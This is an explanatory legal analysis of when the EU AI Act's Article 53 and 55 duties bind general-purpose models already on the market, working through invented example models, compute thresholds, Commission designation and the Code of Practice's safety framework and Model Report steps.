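# Which EU AI Act duties for systemic-risk models can still be met after a model is released

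## What do Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act require?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns the large models that many of these products run on. The 2021 proposal had no such chapter; the Council and the European Parliament added it later, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the Parliament's research service.

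Articles 53 and 55, in Chapter V, set out eight duties for companies that develop general-purpose models. Article 53 applies to these models generally, while Article 55 applies only to the most advanced ones. Some of the duties concern work a company does while training a model, but a model can become subject to the duties after training has ended and people are already using it. How much the company can still do at that point varies greatly by duty.

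### General-purpose AI models and their providers

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models. According to the European Commission's Q&A on the Act, a model becomes an AI system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

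Developers make these models in stages. After some small experimental runs, they pre-train the model on a very large body of text, images or other data. The training procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. The weights are the result of pre-training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Developers then fine-tune the model with shorter training on selected examples, which adapts it to particular tasks or teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. When they release the model, some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let users reach it only through those servers (a hosted model). Others publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model).

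The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model contains no number, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025, "the Guidelines") provide one. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters takes roughly 10^23 operations. The threshold is only a guide. A model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech exceeds the threshold and is still not a general-purpose model.

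The duties fall on the provider, which is the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply even if the provider is based outside the EU or offers the model for free. A company that uploads its model to another company's public repository remains the provider. A model is "placed on the market", or released, when the provider first makes it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. This can be through an API (a connection through which other companies' software can use the model), a download, a mobile app or a copy on a customer's own machines. The European Commission also counts purely internal use as release if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

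### When a model poses systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

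One of the two ways a model enters this class is by having high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has them once the computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. This total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data that the provider keeps private, but not computation for testing. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, but not on the basis of its safeguards, because the European Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they address. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the level that counts as "most advanced" is not fixed, and the 10^25 threshold is under review.

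The European Commission can also designate a particular model as posing systemic risk if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria it lists include the results of capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools.

A model that is already on the market can be classified as a systemic-risk model in either way. A provider may keep training a released model until its total training compute passes the threshold, so the Commission expects providers to keep counting compute after release. The number of users can't be known until people start using the model.

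### The eight duties

The table gives the duties as they stood in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The wording of the first four comes from the European Commission's *Article 53*, and the wording of the other four comes from *Article 55*. Several of the duties mention the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

| Provision | What the provider must do |
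|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) | Write technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, keep it current, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. |
| Article 53(1)(b) | Give companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems enough current information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. |
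| Article 53(1)(c) | Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular find and respect the notices with which rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining. |
| Article 53(1)(d) | Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template. |
| Article 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and document that testing. |
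| Article 55(1)(b) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use. |
| Article 55(1)(c) | Keep track of serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. |
| Article 55(1)(d) | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. |

Annex XI to the Act sets the minimum contents of the documentation that goes to the authorities, and Annex XII sets them for the documentation that goes to other companies. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and make its weights and the main information about it public, are exempt from points (a) and (b) of Article 53(1). The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the provider of an open-weight model with systemic risk must meet all eight duties.

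In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but changed none of the eight duties. Its only change to Chapter V was to Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The duties keep their old wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, and in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which copies the consolidated text from the EU's official database. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a later deadline for models already on the market on that date. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* for the news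 site The Next Web.

### The Guidelines and the Code

Articles 53 and 55 leave much open to interpretation. The Act sets no numerical threshold for an "adequate" level of cybersecurity or a "sufficiently detailed" summary. Two documents from July 2025 narrow the possible interpretations, but neither is legally binding.

The European Commission's Guidelines of 18 July 2025 set out how it interprets the scope of the duties. They do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces Chapter V, and it has announced that it will base its enforcement on this interpretation. A provider may interpret the Act differently but should expect to have to defend that interpretation, if necessary in court. The Commission can amend or withdraw the Guidelines.

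The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* links the Transparency and Copyright chapters to Article 53 and the Safety and Security chapter to Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. The 21 signatories to the full Code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and Alibaba, both known for open-weight models, are not listed as signatories.

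A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties and must show in another adequate way that it meets them. The European Commission suggests comparing the company's own measures with the Code's point by point, and warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

In a recital to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council wrote that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised European standard, a technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request, would give a provider that presumption. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid throughout the EU by a formal act, so the passage of the Guidelines that mentions this power is out of date. A provider who misses a step in the Code has therefore not, by that alone, broken the Act. If a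 provider is late with one of the Code's steps and its model is already on the market, it may still be able to satisfy the corresponding article by other means.

### The lifecycle of a model

Whether a duty can begin late depends partly on how long it lasts. The European Commission defines a model's lifecycle broadly, starting with the large pre-training run and including everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. It does so because developers often derive one model from another, which the Commission acknowledges makes it hard to tell where a single model begins and ends. For example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), store the weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation), or merge the weights of several models.

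Most of the duties continue throughout the model's lifecycle. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and keep applying its copyright policy. It must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously, with more thorough rounds at regular intervals and before key decisions. A recital to the Act extends the cybersecurity duty, "if appropriate", to the entire lifecycle, and incident reporting makes sense only as an ongoing task. The public summary of training content is the closest to a one-time duty, although the AI Office's template specifies when to update it.

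Under this reading, a provider that comes under the duties late can start meeting a continuing duty on any day. It can also improve a released model without starting again, because later fine-tuning leaves the model legally the same. But the lifecycle begins with pre-training, so it also covers months of decisions the provider made long before release, and Article 55(1)(b) expressly includes risks that stem from development.

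A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a change as significant if it used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. When it wrote the Guidelines, the Commission thought few modifications would reach that threshold.

### Three questions for a released model

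The Act has no general rule on what a provider must do when it can no longer fulfil part of a duty. The European Commission has addressed this problem for models released before 2 August 2025. Their providers need not retrain a model, or make it unlearn data, where this is impossible for past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify such gaps. The concession is narrow, but the practical reasons for it apply to any model whose training is over. Open-weight release adds another obstacle, because a provider cannot change copies that other people have downloaded.

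From this come three questions to put to each duty:

1. Does the duty concern a continuing state, such as a level of security, or a past act, such as a decision made during training?
2. Do the records, data and earlier versions of the model that the duty calls for still exist?
3. Does the provider still control the copies that people are using?

A duty can be met in full if it concerns an ongoing state of affairs, the necessary material exists, and the provider controls every copy it has to change. It can be met in part if the provider can do some of what the article requires but the rest depends on lost records, past decisions or copies that others control. It cannot be met if everything important it requires had to be done in the past or is beyond the provider's control. These categories describe what a provider can do from now on and do not excuse past breaches.

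The duty to secure a hosted model is easy to meet after release, because Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate protection, which depends on the security in place now. Suppose the provider let too many employees copy the weights in the months after release. It can still restrict access, encrypt the stored weights and monitor the servers, since the copies in use are on machines it controls. None of these steps requires records from the training period. Unless someone has already taken the weights, the provider can meet the duty in full from the day it takes these steps.

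If a provider trained a model on text from the web without checking which rights holders had reserved their works, it cannot meet the duty to respect those reservations for that model after release. It can still write a copyright policy, follow it in all later training, and delete the works from its storage. But these steps don't change which works were used in pre-training, and the weights still bear the effects of those works. To choose different data, the provider would have to repeat the large pre-training run, which on the Commission's reading would begin the lifecycle of another model.

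## From what date do the duties bind a model that is already released?

A provider that releases a model after 2 August 2025, when Chapter V began to apply, must meet the Article 53 duties from the day of release. If the model already poses systemic risk, the provider must also meet the Article 55 duties from that day. A model already in use can come under Article 55 in several ways, and the start date depends on which applies. The 2027 deadline in the table comes from Article 111(3). The other dates follow from the European Commission's Guidelines, so the Court of Justice could decide otherwise.

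| What happens | When Article 55 starts to bind the provider |
|---|---|
| The provider released the model before 2 August 2025. | By 2 August 2027 |
| The provider's own later training takes the model past 10^25 operations. | When the total passes the threshold |
| The Commission finds that a model had high-impact capabilities and that its provider never notified it (Article 52(1)). | When the model first met the condition, which may be long before the Commission finds out |
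| The Commission accepts that a model poses no systemic risk and later reverses that decision. | Probably on the day of the reversal |
| The Commission designates a model for equivalent capabilities or impact (Article 52(4)). | When the Commission informs the provider |
| Another company modifies a systemic-risk model, using more than a third of the original computation. | When that company releases its version |

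### Models released before August 2025

Article 111(3) requires providers of these models to "take the necessary steps in order to comply" by 2 August 2027. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission says the Act will apply to them from that date. The article's wording suggests that providers should prepare earlier, but it sets no intermediate deadline.

Suppose a provider trains an open-weight model, Alder, with 4 × 10^25 operations and releases it on 10 March 2025. In January 2026 the provider trains Alder further and publishes a better version. Although this version comes out after August 2025, it is legally still the same model, and the European Commission applies the 2027 deadline to an older model throughout its lifecycle. The provider can therefore publish improved versions of Alder until 2 August 2027 without meeting the duties, while a competitor that starts a new pre-training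 run must comply from the day it releases the result.

The delay may also help the provider to contest Alder's classification. When a provider notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue that the model is an exception (Article 52(2)). The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced models at that time, and a model that was among the best in early 2025 may be well behind the best in 2027. The provider has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, and Alder exceeds it fourfold, which weakens the case. The duties still apply while the provider contests the classification.

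### How EU law treats other older products

The Act is more lenient towards older AI systems than towards older models. Under Article 111(2), the rules for high-risk systems cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after those rules start to apply. The cut-off was 2 August 2026, but the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* ties it to the start of the high-risk rules, now December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. If a company releases a program for ranking job applicants in October 2027 and never significantly redesigns it, those rules will never apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

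Providers of older general-purpose models get extra time but no such exemption, even if they leave the model unchanged. The EU's 2026 amendment to Article 111 kept their deadline and added a similar one for AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Providers that had released such systems before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), which requires machine-readable marks on the output.

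EU law on medical devices separates duties that a manufacturer can start to meet for an existing device from those that would require a new design. The Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, has applied since 26 May 2021. Its Article 120 allows manufacturers to keep selling certain devices with older certificates for a transitional period if, among other conditions, the design and intended purpose do not change significantly. But for these devices, the new rules on monitoring devices in use, reporting incidents and registering products replaced the old ones from the start.

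Under a similar approach in the AI Act, providers of older models would have had to report serious incidents from August 2025 but would have had more time to meet the duties that depend on training. Article 111(3) instead sets one deadline for all duties, including those that providers could have met immediately. The comparison is limited because Article 120 covers new units of an old design, each of which reaches the market separately, whereas a provider places a model on the market only once.

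### Models that pass the threshold after release

Birch, the next invented model, comes out on 6 October 2025 after an estimated 8 × 10^24 operations of training. Article 53 binds its provider from that day. The provider continues to train Birch, and on 20 April 2026 the total passes 10^25 operations. From then on, the law presumes that Birch has high-impact capabilities, and all four Article 55 duties apply without a transition period. The provider may have to notify the Commission earlier, once it can foresee that Birch will pass the threshold.

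Suppose the provider doesn't notify the Commission, which finds out in November. The Commission can then designate Birch as a systemic-risk model (European Commission, *Article 52*). The duties have applied since 20 April, so this kind of designation doesn't set their start date. If the provider has done nothing about them, it has been in breach of Article 55 for about seven months, in addition to its failure to notify. The Commission had no enforcement powers before 2 August 2026, but providers of the most advanced models still had to comply during that first year (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

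The date can be uncertain because providers only estimate their training computation. They may track the use of their processors or calculate the figure from the model's architecture. The European Commission accepts any method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If Birch's estimate at release is 8 × 10^24 operations, the true total could therefore be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which would put it over the threshold on its first day. A provider that estimated carefully has a good argument for relying on its own figure, and the Commission expects the provider to document the assumptions and uncertainties behind that figure.

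The start date is harder to fix for a model that has high-impact capabilities but took less than 10^25 operations to train. Article 51(1)(a) covers such a model. But until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, its Guidelines require notification only when a model passes the compute threshold or results from a sufficiently large modification of a systemic-risk model. A provider could therefore become subject to Article 55 with no event to alert it. Designation under Article 52(4) would give the provider and the Commission a definite date.

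Birch's provider could have notified the Commission in April 2026 and argued that Birch was well behind the most advanced models. Article 55 would still have bound the provider while the Commission considered the argument. If the Commission had accepted the argument on 1 July, the duties would have ended when it informed the provider.

Even after the Commission accepts the provider's argument, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its decision, and under the Guidelines the model "becomes" a systemic-risk model. That wording suggests that the duties start on the day of the reversal, which makes sense if Birch has improved since July but less sense if the provider misled the Commission. An ordinary rejection confirms that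 the duties have applied since the model met the condition, so a provider that supplied misleading information would be better off than one whose honest argument failed. The Guidelines don't distinguish between changed facts and misleading information. The Commission can also designate the model under Article 52(4) despite having accepted the provider's argument.

### Models that the Commission designates

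Under Article 52(4), the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whether or not it meets the compute threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports its supervision of general-purpose models. The duties apply from the moment the Commission informs the provider.

Neither the Act nor the Guidelines give the provider time to prepare, but it should have some warning. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives companies a right to be heard before an individual decision that would affect them adversely, so the Commission sends the provider a draft decision before rejecting its argument against classification. The same right should apply before designation. However, the Act does not specify how much time this gives the provider, and a hearing does not postpone the duties once the Commission has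 decided.

Designation gives providers of open-source models six new duties on one day, compared with four for other providers, because they lose their exemption from the two documentation duties in Article 53. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU if it relied on the open-source exemption from that requirement.

It is unclear how designation interacts with the 2027 deadline for older models. Suppose a company released a third invented model, Cedar, on 3 February 2025, after training it with 5 × 10^24 operations. On 1 October 2026, the Commission tells the company that it has designated Cedar as a systemic-risk model. The Article 55 duties might start that day or ten months later, on 2 August 2027.

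The argument for October 2026 rests on the Guidelines, which make the duties apply on designation and contain no exception for older models. The Commission has had the power to designate models since 2 August 2025. A delay would also weaken a designation made because the Commission found that this particular model posed systemic risk.

The argument for August 2027 rests on Article 111(3) of the Act, which covers all "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" and has no exception for designated models. The Commission accepts that the deadline covers an older model throughout its lifecycle, and its FAQ gives the same date without qualification. This is the stronger argument, because non-binding guidelines cannot shorten a deadline in a regulation. An early designation would still be useful, because the provider would know what to prepare for and the model would appear on the Commission's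 public list. The conflict cannot arise for designations after 2 August 2027, when providers of older models will no longer have extra time. If the company had released Cedar in September 2025, the duties would clearly have started on 1 October 2026.

Cedar's provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation from 1 April 2027, six months after the decision. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it must submit the request through EU SEND, a secure platform for documents. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation, so it is of little use to a provider that only thinks the Commission was wrong from the start. The Commission may decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.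 Nothing in Article 52 suspends the duties in the meantime. If the 2027 deadline applies to designated models, the Commission could withdraw Cedar's designation before the duties take effect.

A company can still bring a legal challenge during the six-month wait. Under the EU treaties, it normally has two months to ask the EU courts to annul a decision addressed to it. The decision remains in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

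Article 52(5) lets a provider request reassessment only if the Commission designated its model under Article 52(4). Birch came under the duties because of the amount of computation used to train it, so its provider has no equivalent right, even if the most advanced models later far surpass Birch.

### Models that another company modifies

A different company makes the last invented model, Dogwood, from Alder's published weights. It uses 1.5 × 10^25 operations, more than a third of Alder's training computation (about 1.33 × 10^25), so under the European Commission's one-third rule it becomes Dogwood's provider. It releases Dogwood on 1 September 2026, and the Commission presumes that Dogwood has high-impact capabilities because Alder does.

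Dogwood's provider must comply from 1 September 2026, eleven months before Alder's. This follows because the Guidelines treat Dogwood as a separate model, and its provider released it after August 2025, although the Guidelines give no example with this combination of dates. A company that builds on Alder does not get the extra time that Alder's provider has.

Under Article 53, the company has to document only its own modification, and its copyright policy and public summary have to cover only the data it added. The Commission does not limit the Article 55 duties in this way, so Dogwood's provider must evaluate the whole model and assess all its systemic risks, even though another company did most of the training.

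If the company doesn't know and cannot estimate how much computation went into Alder, a fixed figure replaces the one-third rule. For a systemic-risk model, the fixed figure is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a quarter of the figure that would otherwise apply to Alder. For other general-purpose models, the fixed figure is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations.

It can also be unclear who made the change, as when a provider lets customers fine-tune a model through an API while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control over the weights an important factor. If it decides that the original provider made the change, the result is still the same model and keeps its existing deadline.

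The one-third rule can leave no company responsible for a model above the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company adds 10^24 operations of training to another company's model, which took 9.5 × 10^24 to train. The original training counts toward the modified model's total, which is now 1.05 × 10^25, above the threshold. But the modification used only about a tenth as much computation as the original training, so the one-third rule does not make the modifying company a provider. The original provider did not make the change, and its own model remains below the threshold. To hold the modifying company responsible, the Commission would have to rely on the more general test behind the rule, which is whether the change significantly affected the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

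### Has the Commission used these powers?

As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have announced any designation or published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. But the AI Office already treats some providers as subject to Article 55. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models.

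The Guidelines also appear to be unchanged since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates them to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another. Both dates look like mistakes, because the thresholds and deadlines it describes match the 2025 text.

The compute threshold remains at 10^25 while the Commission reviews it. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art (ai-act-law.eu). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, MLex, 2025). The review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but work on the systemic-risk criteria was not, according to an internal note described in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*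 (LexisNexis, 2026). In April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

A new threshold could change whether Article 55 applies to models already in use. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the law would no longer presume that Alder and Birch have high-impact capabilities, but Article 55 would still apply to either model if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models. If the Commission lowered the threshold or added a capability benchmark, a released model such as Cedar could come under Article 55 without any change to the model or its use. The Commission would make either change through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council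 can block. This process would give providers some notice, but Article 51 does not guarantee a transition period, so the Commission would have to include one in the delegated act.

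## Can steps that were due before release be taken late?

Most of the steps with deadlines in the Act and the Code are due at or before release. A provider whose model comes under Article 55 only after release has missed those deadlines before it had any duty to meet them. It can still take almost all of the steps late, but it can no longer decide not to release the model, because people outside the company already have it.

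The Act sets deadlines for two of the steps, notifying the Commission and appointing a representative in the EU. The other steps come from the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes the chapter's full text as *Safety & Security Chapter* on its website about the Act. The table shows the deadlines for Birch, the invented model that came out on 6 October 2025 and passed 10^25 operations on 20 April 2026. In this example, Birch's provider is based outside the EU, has signed the Code and did not foresee passing the threshold.

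| Step | Deadline | Date for Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission (Article 52(1)) | Two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after the provider learns that it will | 4 May 2026 |
| Appoint an EU representative (Article 54) | Before release | Before 6 October 2025 |
| Confirm a safety framework (Code) | Four weeks after notification and two weeks before release | 1 June 2026 and 22 September 2025 |
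| Complete a full risk assessment and find the risks acceptable (Code) | Before release | Before 6 October 2025 |
| Give the AI Office a Model Report (Code) | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | 6 or 27 October 2025 |

Birch's provider could not have known in September 2025 that it needed a safety framework. The Code's drafters probably had in mind companies that would know this in advance. Its chairs wrote that they expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and such companies plan their largest training runs well ahead.

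### Notifying the Commission

In a short notification, the provider reports its estimate of training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and explains how it calculated the figure. The European Commission expects providers to make a first estimate before the large pre-training run, when they allocate processors. If that estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks for notifying start then, so many notifications should arrive months before release.

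A provider that notifies the AI Office after release can still supply the same information, but the Office loses the advance warning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 112*, early notice lets the Office anticipate a release and lets the provider start working with the Office. The recital describes this as especially important for planned open-source releases, because compliance may be more difficult once the model is out.

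Late notification is a breach, but a provider that discovers its mistake has a good reason to notify at once. Article 52(2) allows it to argue "with its notification" that its model is an exception (European Commission). If the Commission finds and designates the model first, the provider may lose that opportunity, and it has no right to request reassessment later.

The two-week notification period can't start before the duty to notify applies. When Chapter V began to apply on 2 August 2025, some providers had already trained a systemic-risk model that they planned to release later. The Commission expected them to notify it of the model by 16 August, however long they had known about the model's compute. For the older model Alder, the deadline is probably 2 August 2027, as it is for the other duties. Cedar's provider does not have to notify the Commission, because Article 52(1) requires notification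 only for models with high-impact capabilities, and the Commission designated Cedar for capabilities or impact equivalent to those.

### Appointing a representative in the EU

A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative established in the EU, by written mandate, before releasing a general-purpose model. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Medical Devices Regulation contain similar requirements. Under Article 54, as published by the Future of Life Institute, the representative verifies that the provider has written the technical documentation and met its duties under Articles 53 and 55, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after release, and answers requests from the AI Office.

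The provider can sign a mandate at any time, and the representative can then start all of these tasks. Article 54 sets no new date for an open-source provider that loses its exemption, so the sensible reading is that the provider must appoint a representative immediately.

Finding a willing representative may be harder. If the representative has reason to consider that the provider is breaching its obligations, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. A company that takes on this role for a model with missing records has to judge from the start whether the gaps amount to a breach. This is easier if the provider has already disclosed and explained them.

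### Does Article 55 itself require a check before release?

Article 54 applies "prior to placing" a model on the market, but the list of duties in Article 55 contains no such phrase. The dates for the Article 55 duties come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which cites Articles 55(1) and 56(5) and recitals 110, 114 and 115 as the legal basis for the safety framework.

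Recital 114 is the best evidence that Article 55 implies a check before release. It says providers should evaluate a model as needed, especially before they first release it (European Commission's *Recital 114*). The wording of Article 55(1)(b) also supports this reading, because it covers risks that may stem from the placing on the market, and a provider can prevent such a risk only by assessing it beforehand. The Commission's Guidelines call for more thorough assessment before key decisions, and release is the most obvious of these. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of AI that companies use only internally, gives Article 55 as an example of a duty that can apply before public deployment.

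On the other side, the EU's legislators wrote explicit pre-release requirements where they wanted them, as in Article 54 and in Article 16, which requires high-risk AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment before they reach the market. The Court of Justice has long held that recitals have no binding force of their own. If evaluation before release were an essential part of the duty, Birch's provider could never comply, although the Act clearly applies to models that come to pose systemic risk after release. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the assessment and mitigation duties as continuous along the entire lifecycle, and a continuous duty is more compatible with a late start than a single check would be.

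Christoph Winter, general editor of a new legal commentary on these provisions, says that many of the most important ones have more than one reasonable interpretation (Institute for Law & AI). Here the two interpretations often lead to the same result. If a model already poses systemic risk on the day of release, its provider is in breach if it has evaluated nothing by then, so it has to evaluate the model before release even if the Article requires no check at that point. By the same reasoning, Birch's provider needed an assessment in April 2026 but not in October 2025.

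Designation is harder, because a provider that did not expect it can't complete a full assessment the same day. The Commission would presumably have to allow a reasonable time.

### The safety framework and the decision to release

The safety framework is a company-wide document that describes how the provider assesses systemic risks, the risk levels ("tiers") it uses, the safeguards required at each tier and who is responsible. It also includes an estimate of when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. A provider with other systemic-risk models may already have a framework it can extend to the new one.

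A provider can write all of this after release, but the tiers then constrain it less. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers choose their own tolerance for risk, and that defining the tiers in advance stops them from adjusting it just before a release. A provider that defines its tiers afterwards already knows much about what the model can do and has customers who rely on it, so it has a strong incentive to set the limit just above the model's current level.

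The Code reduces this problem by requiring the provider to define at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so even a late framework commits the provider in advance to a limit on future improvements. The provider can make the framework more credible by defining its tiers before running new evaluations and keeping dated records of both.

The Code's requirement to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable also applies after release. A signatory may go ahead with developing, making available or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. "Making available" includes continued supply, so Birch's provider must decide whether to keep offering Birch. If the risks are unacceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

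Deciding against a model is harder after release than before, because the provider would have to withdraw a product that people use rather than delay its launch. If the provider has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies. A late decision also cannot undo harm that occurred between release and the first assessment. The provider can therefore meet this commitment only in part.

### The Model Report, part by part

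The Model Report describes one model, or several closely related ones, to the AI Office. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the Code set out its contents, and Measures 7.6 and 7.7 cover updates and delivery.

| Measure | What it requires | Can the provider supply it late? |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Description | Architecture, training method and data, versions, actual and expected use, and the principles the model should follow | In full if the training records exist |
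| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, when that would no longer hold, and how the provider decided to proceed | In part |
| 7.3 Risks and safeguards | Evaluation results with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, safeguards, security, and development plans for six months | In full if the provider can run the evaluations now |
| 7.4 External reports | Reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or the reason why no independent evaluator took part | In full for a new assessment |
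| 7.5 Wider changes in risk | New techniques or findings that affect how providers should manage systemic risk | In full, but the information may be old |
| 7.6 Updates | Revisions when the justification weakens, and regular revisions for the most capable models | In full from the first report onwards |
| 7.7 Delivery | Access for the AI Office by release | Access in full, but not by the original date |

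Under the Code, a signatory may deliver its full report up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. But it must send an interim report without delay, containing its reasons for proceeding and the wider changes in risk.

Long after release, a provider can still explain why it considers the risks acceptable now and what would change its mind. Its evidence may be better than it was before release, because it can draw on months of actual use and user feedback rather than only forecasts. But its account of why it released the model should give the reasoning it used at the time. If nobody at the company considered systemic risk in October 2025, the report should say so. Presenting a justification written in 2026 as the reasoning from 2025 would mislead the AI Office.

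The model specification in Measure 7.1 sets out the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. A provider that never had one can write it after release and use it in later fine-tuning, but it will not have guided the original training.

Information about wider changes in risk also becomes less useful over time. Suppose Birch's provider discovered a much cheaper training method in 2025. If the provider had reported this at release, the AI Office could have prepared for other companies to use the method. By the summer of 2026, competitors may already have adopted it.

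### A procedure for starting late

The Code has no separate procedure for providers that come under Article 55 after release, but they can follow its rules on updates. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Such grounds can include further training, access to new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident, or much better evaluation methods. Each update involves a full risk assessment, usually of a model already on the market.

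Birch's provider can follow the same steps for its first report. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Under the rule for updates, it gives the AI Office access to the report within five business days of approving it internally.

After that, whenever a signatory deliberately changes a released model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. If Birch's provider had planned a more capable version for September 2026, it would have had to decide before release whether that version's risks were acceptable, and it could have held the version back. The existing version would have stayed in use unless the provider withdrew it too.

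Updates must take no more than "a reasonable amount of time", which gives a late provider little guidance on its first assessment. The Code sets a more specific deadline in a comparable case. It allows signatories to do less for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model", typically one that has already passed a full assessment. If the reference model loses that status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Like Birch's provider, the signatory then has a model in use and an incomplete assessment. Birch's provider could propose six months to the AI Office as an outer limit, although the Code doesn't grant it that period.

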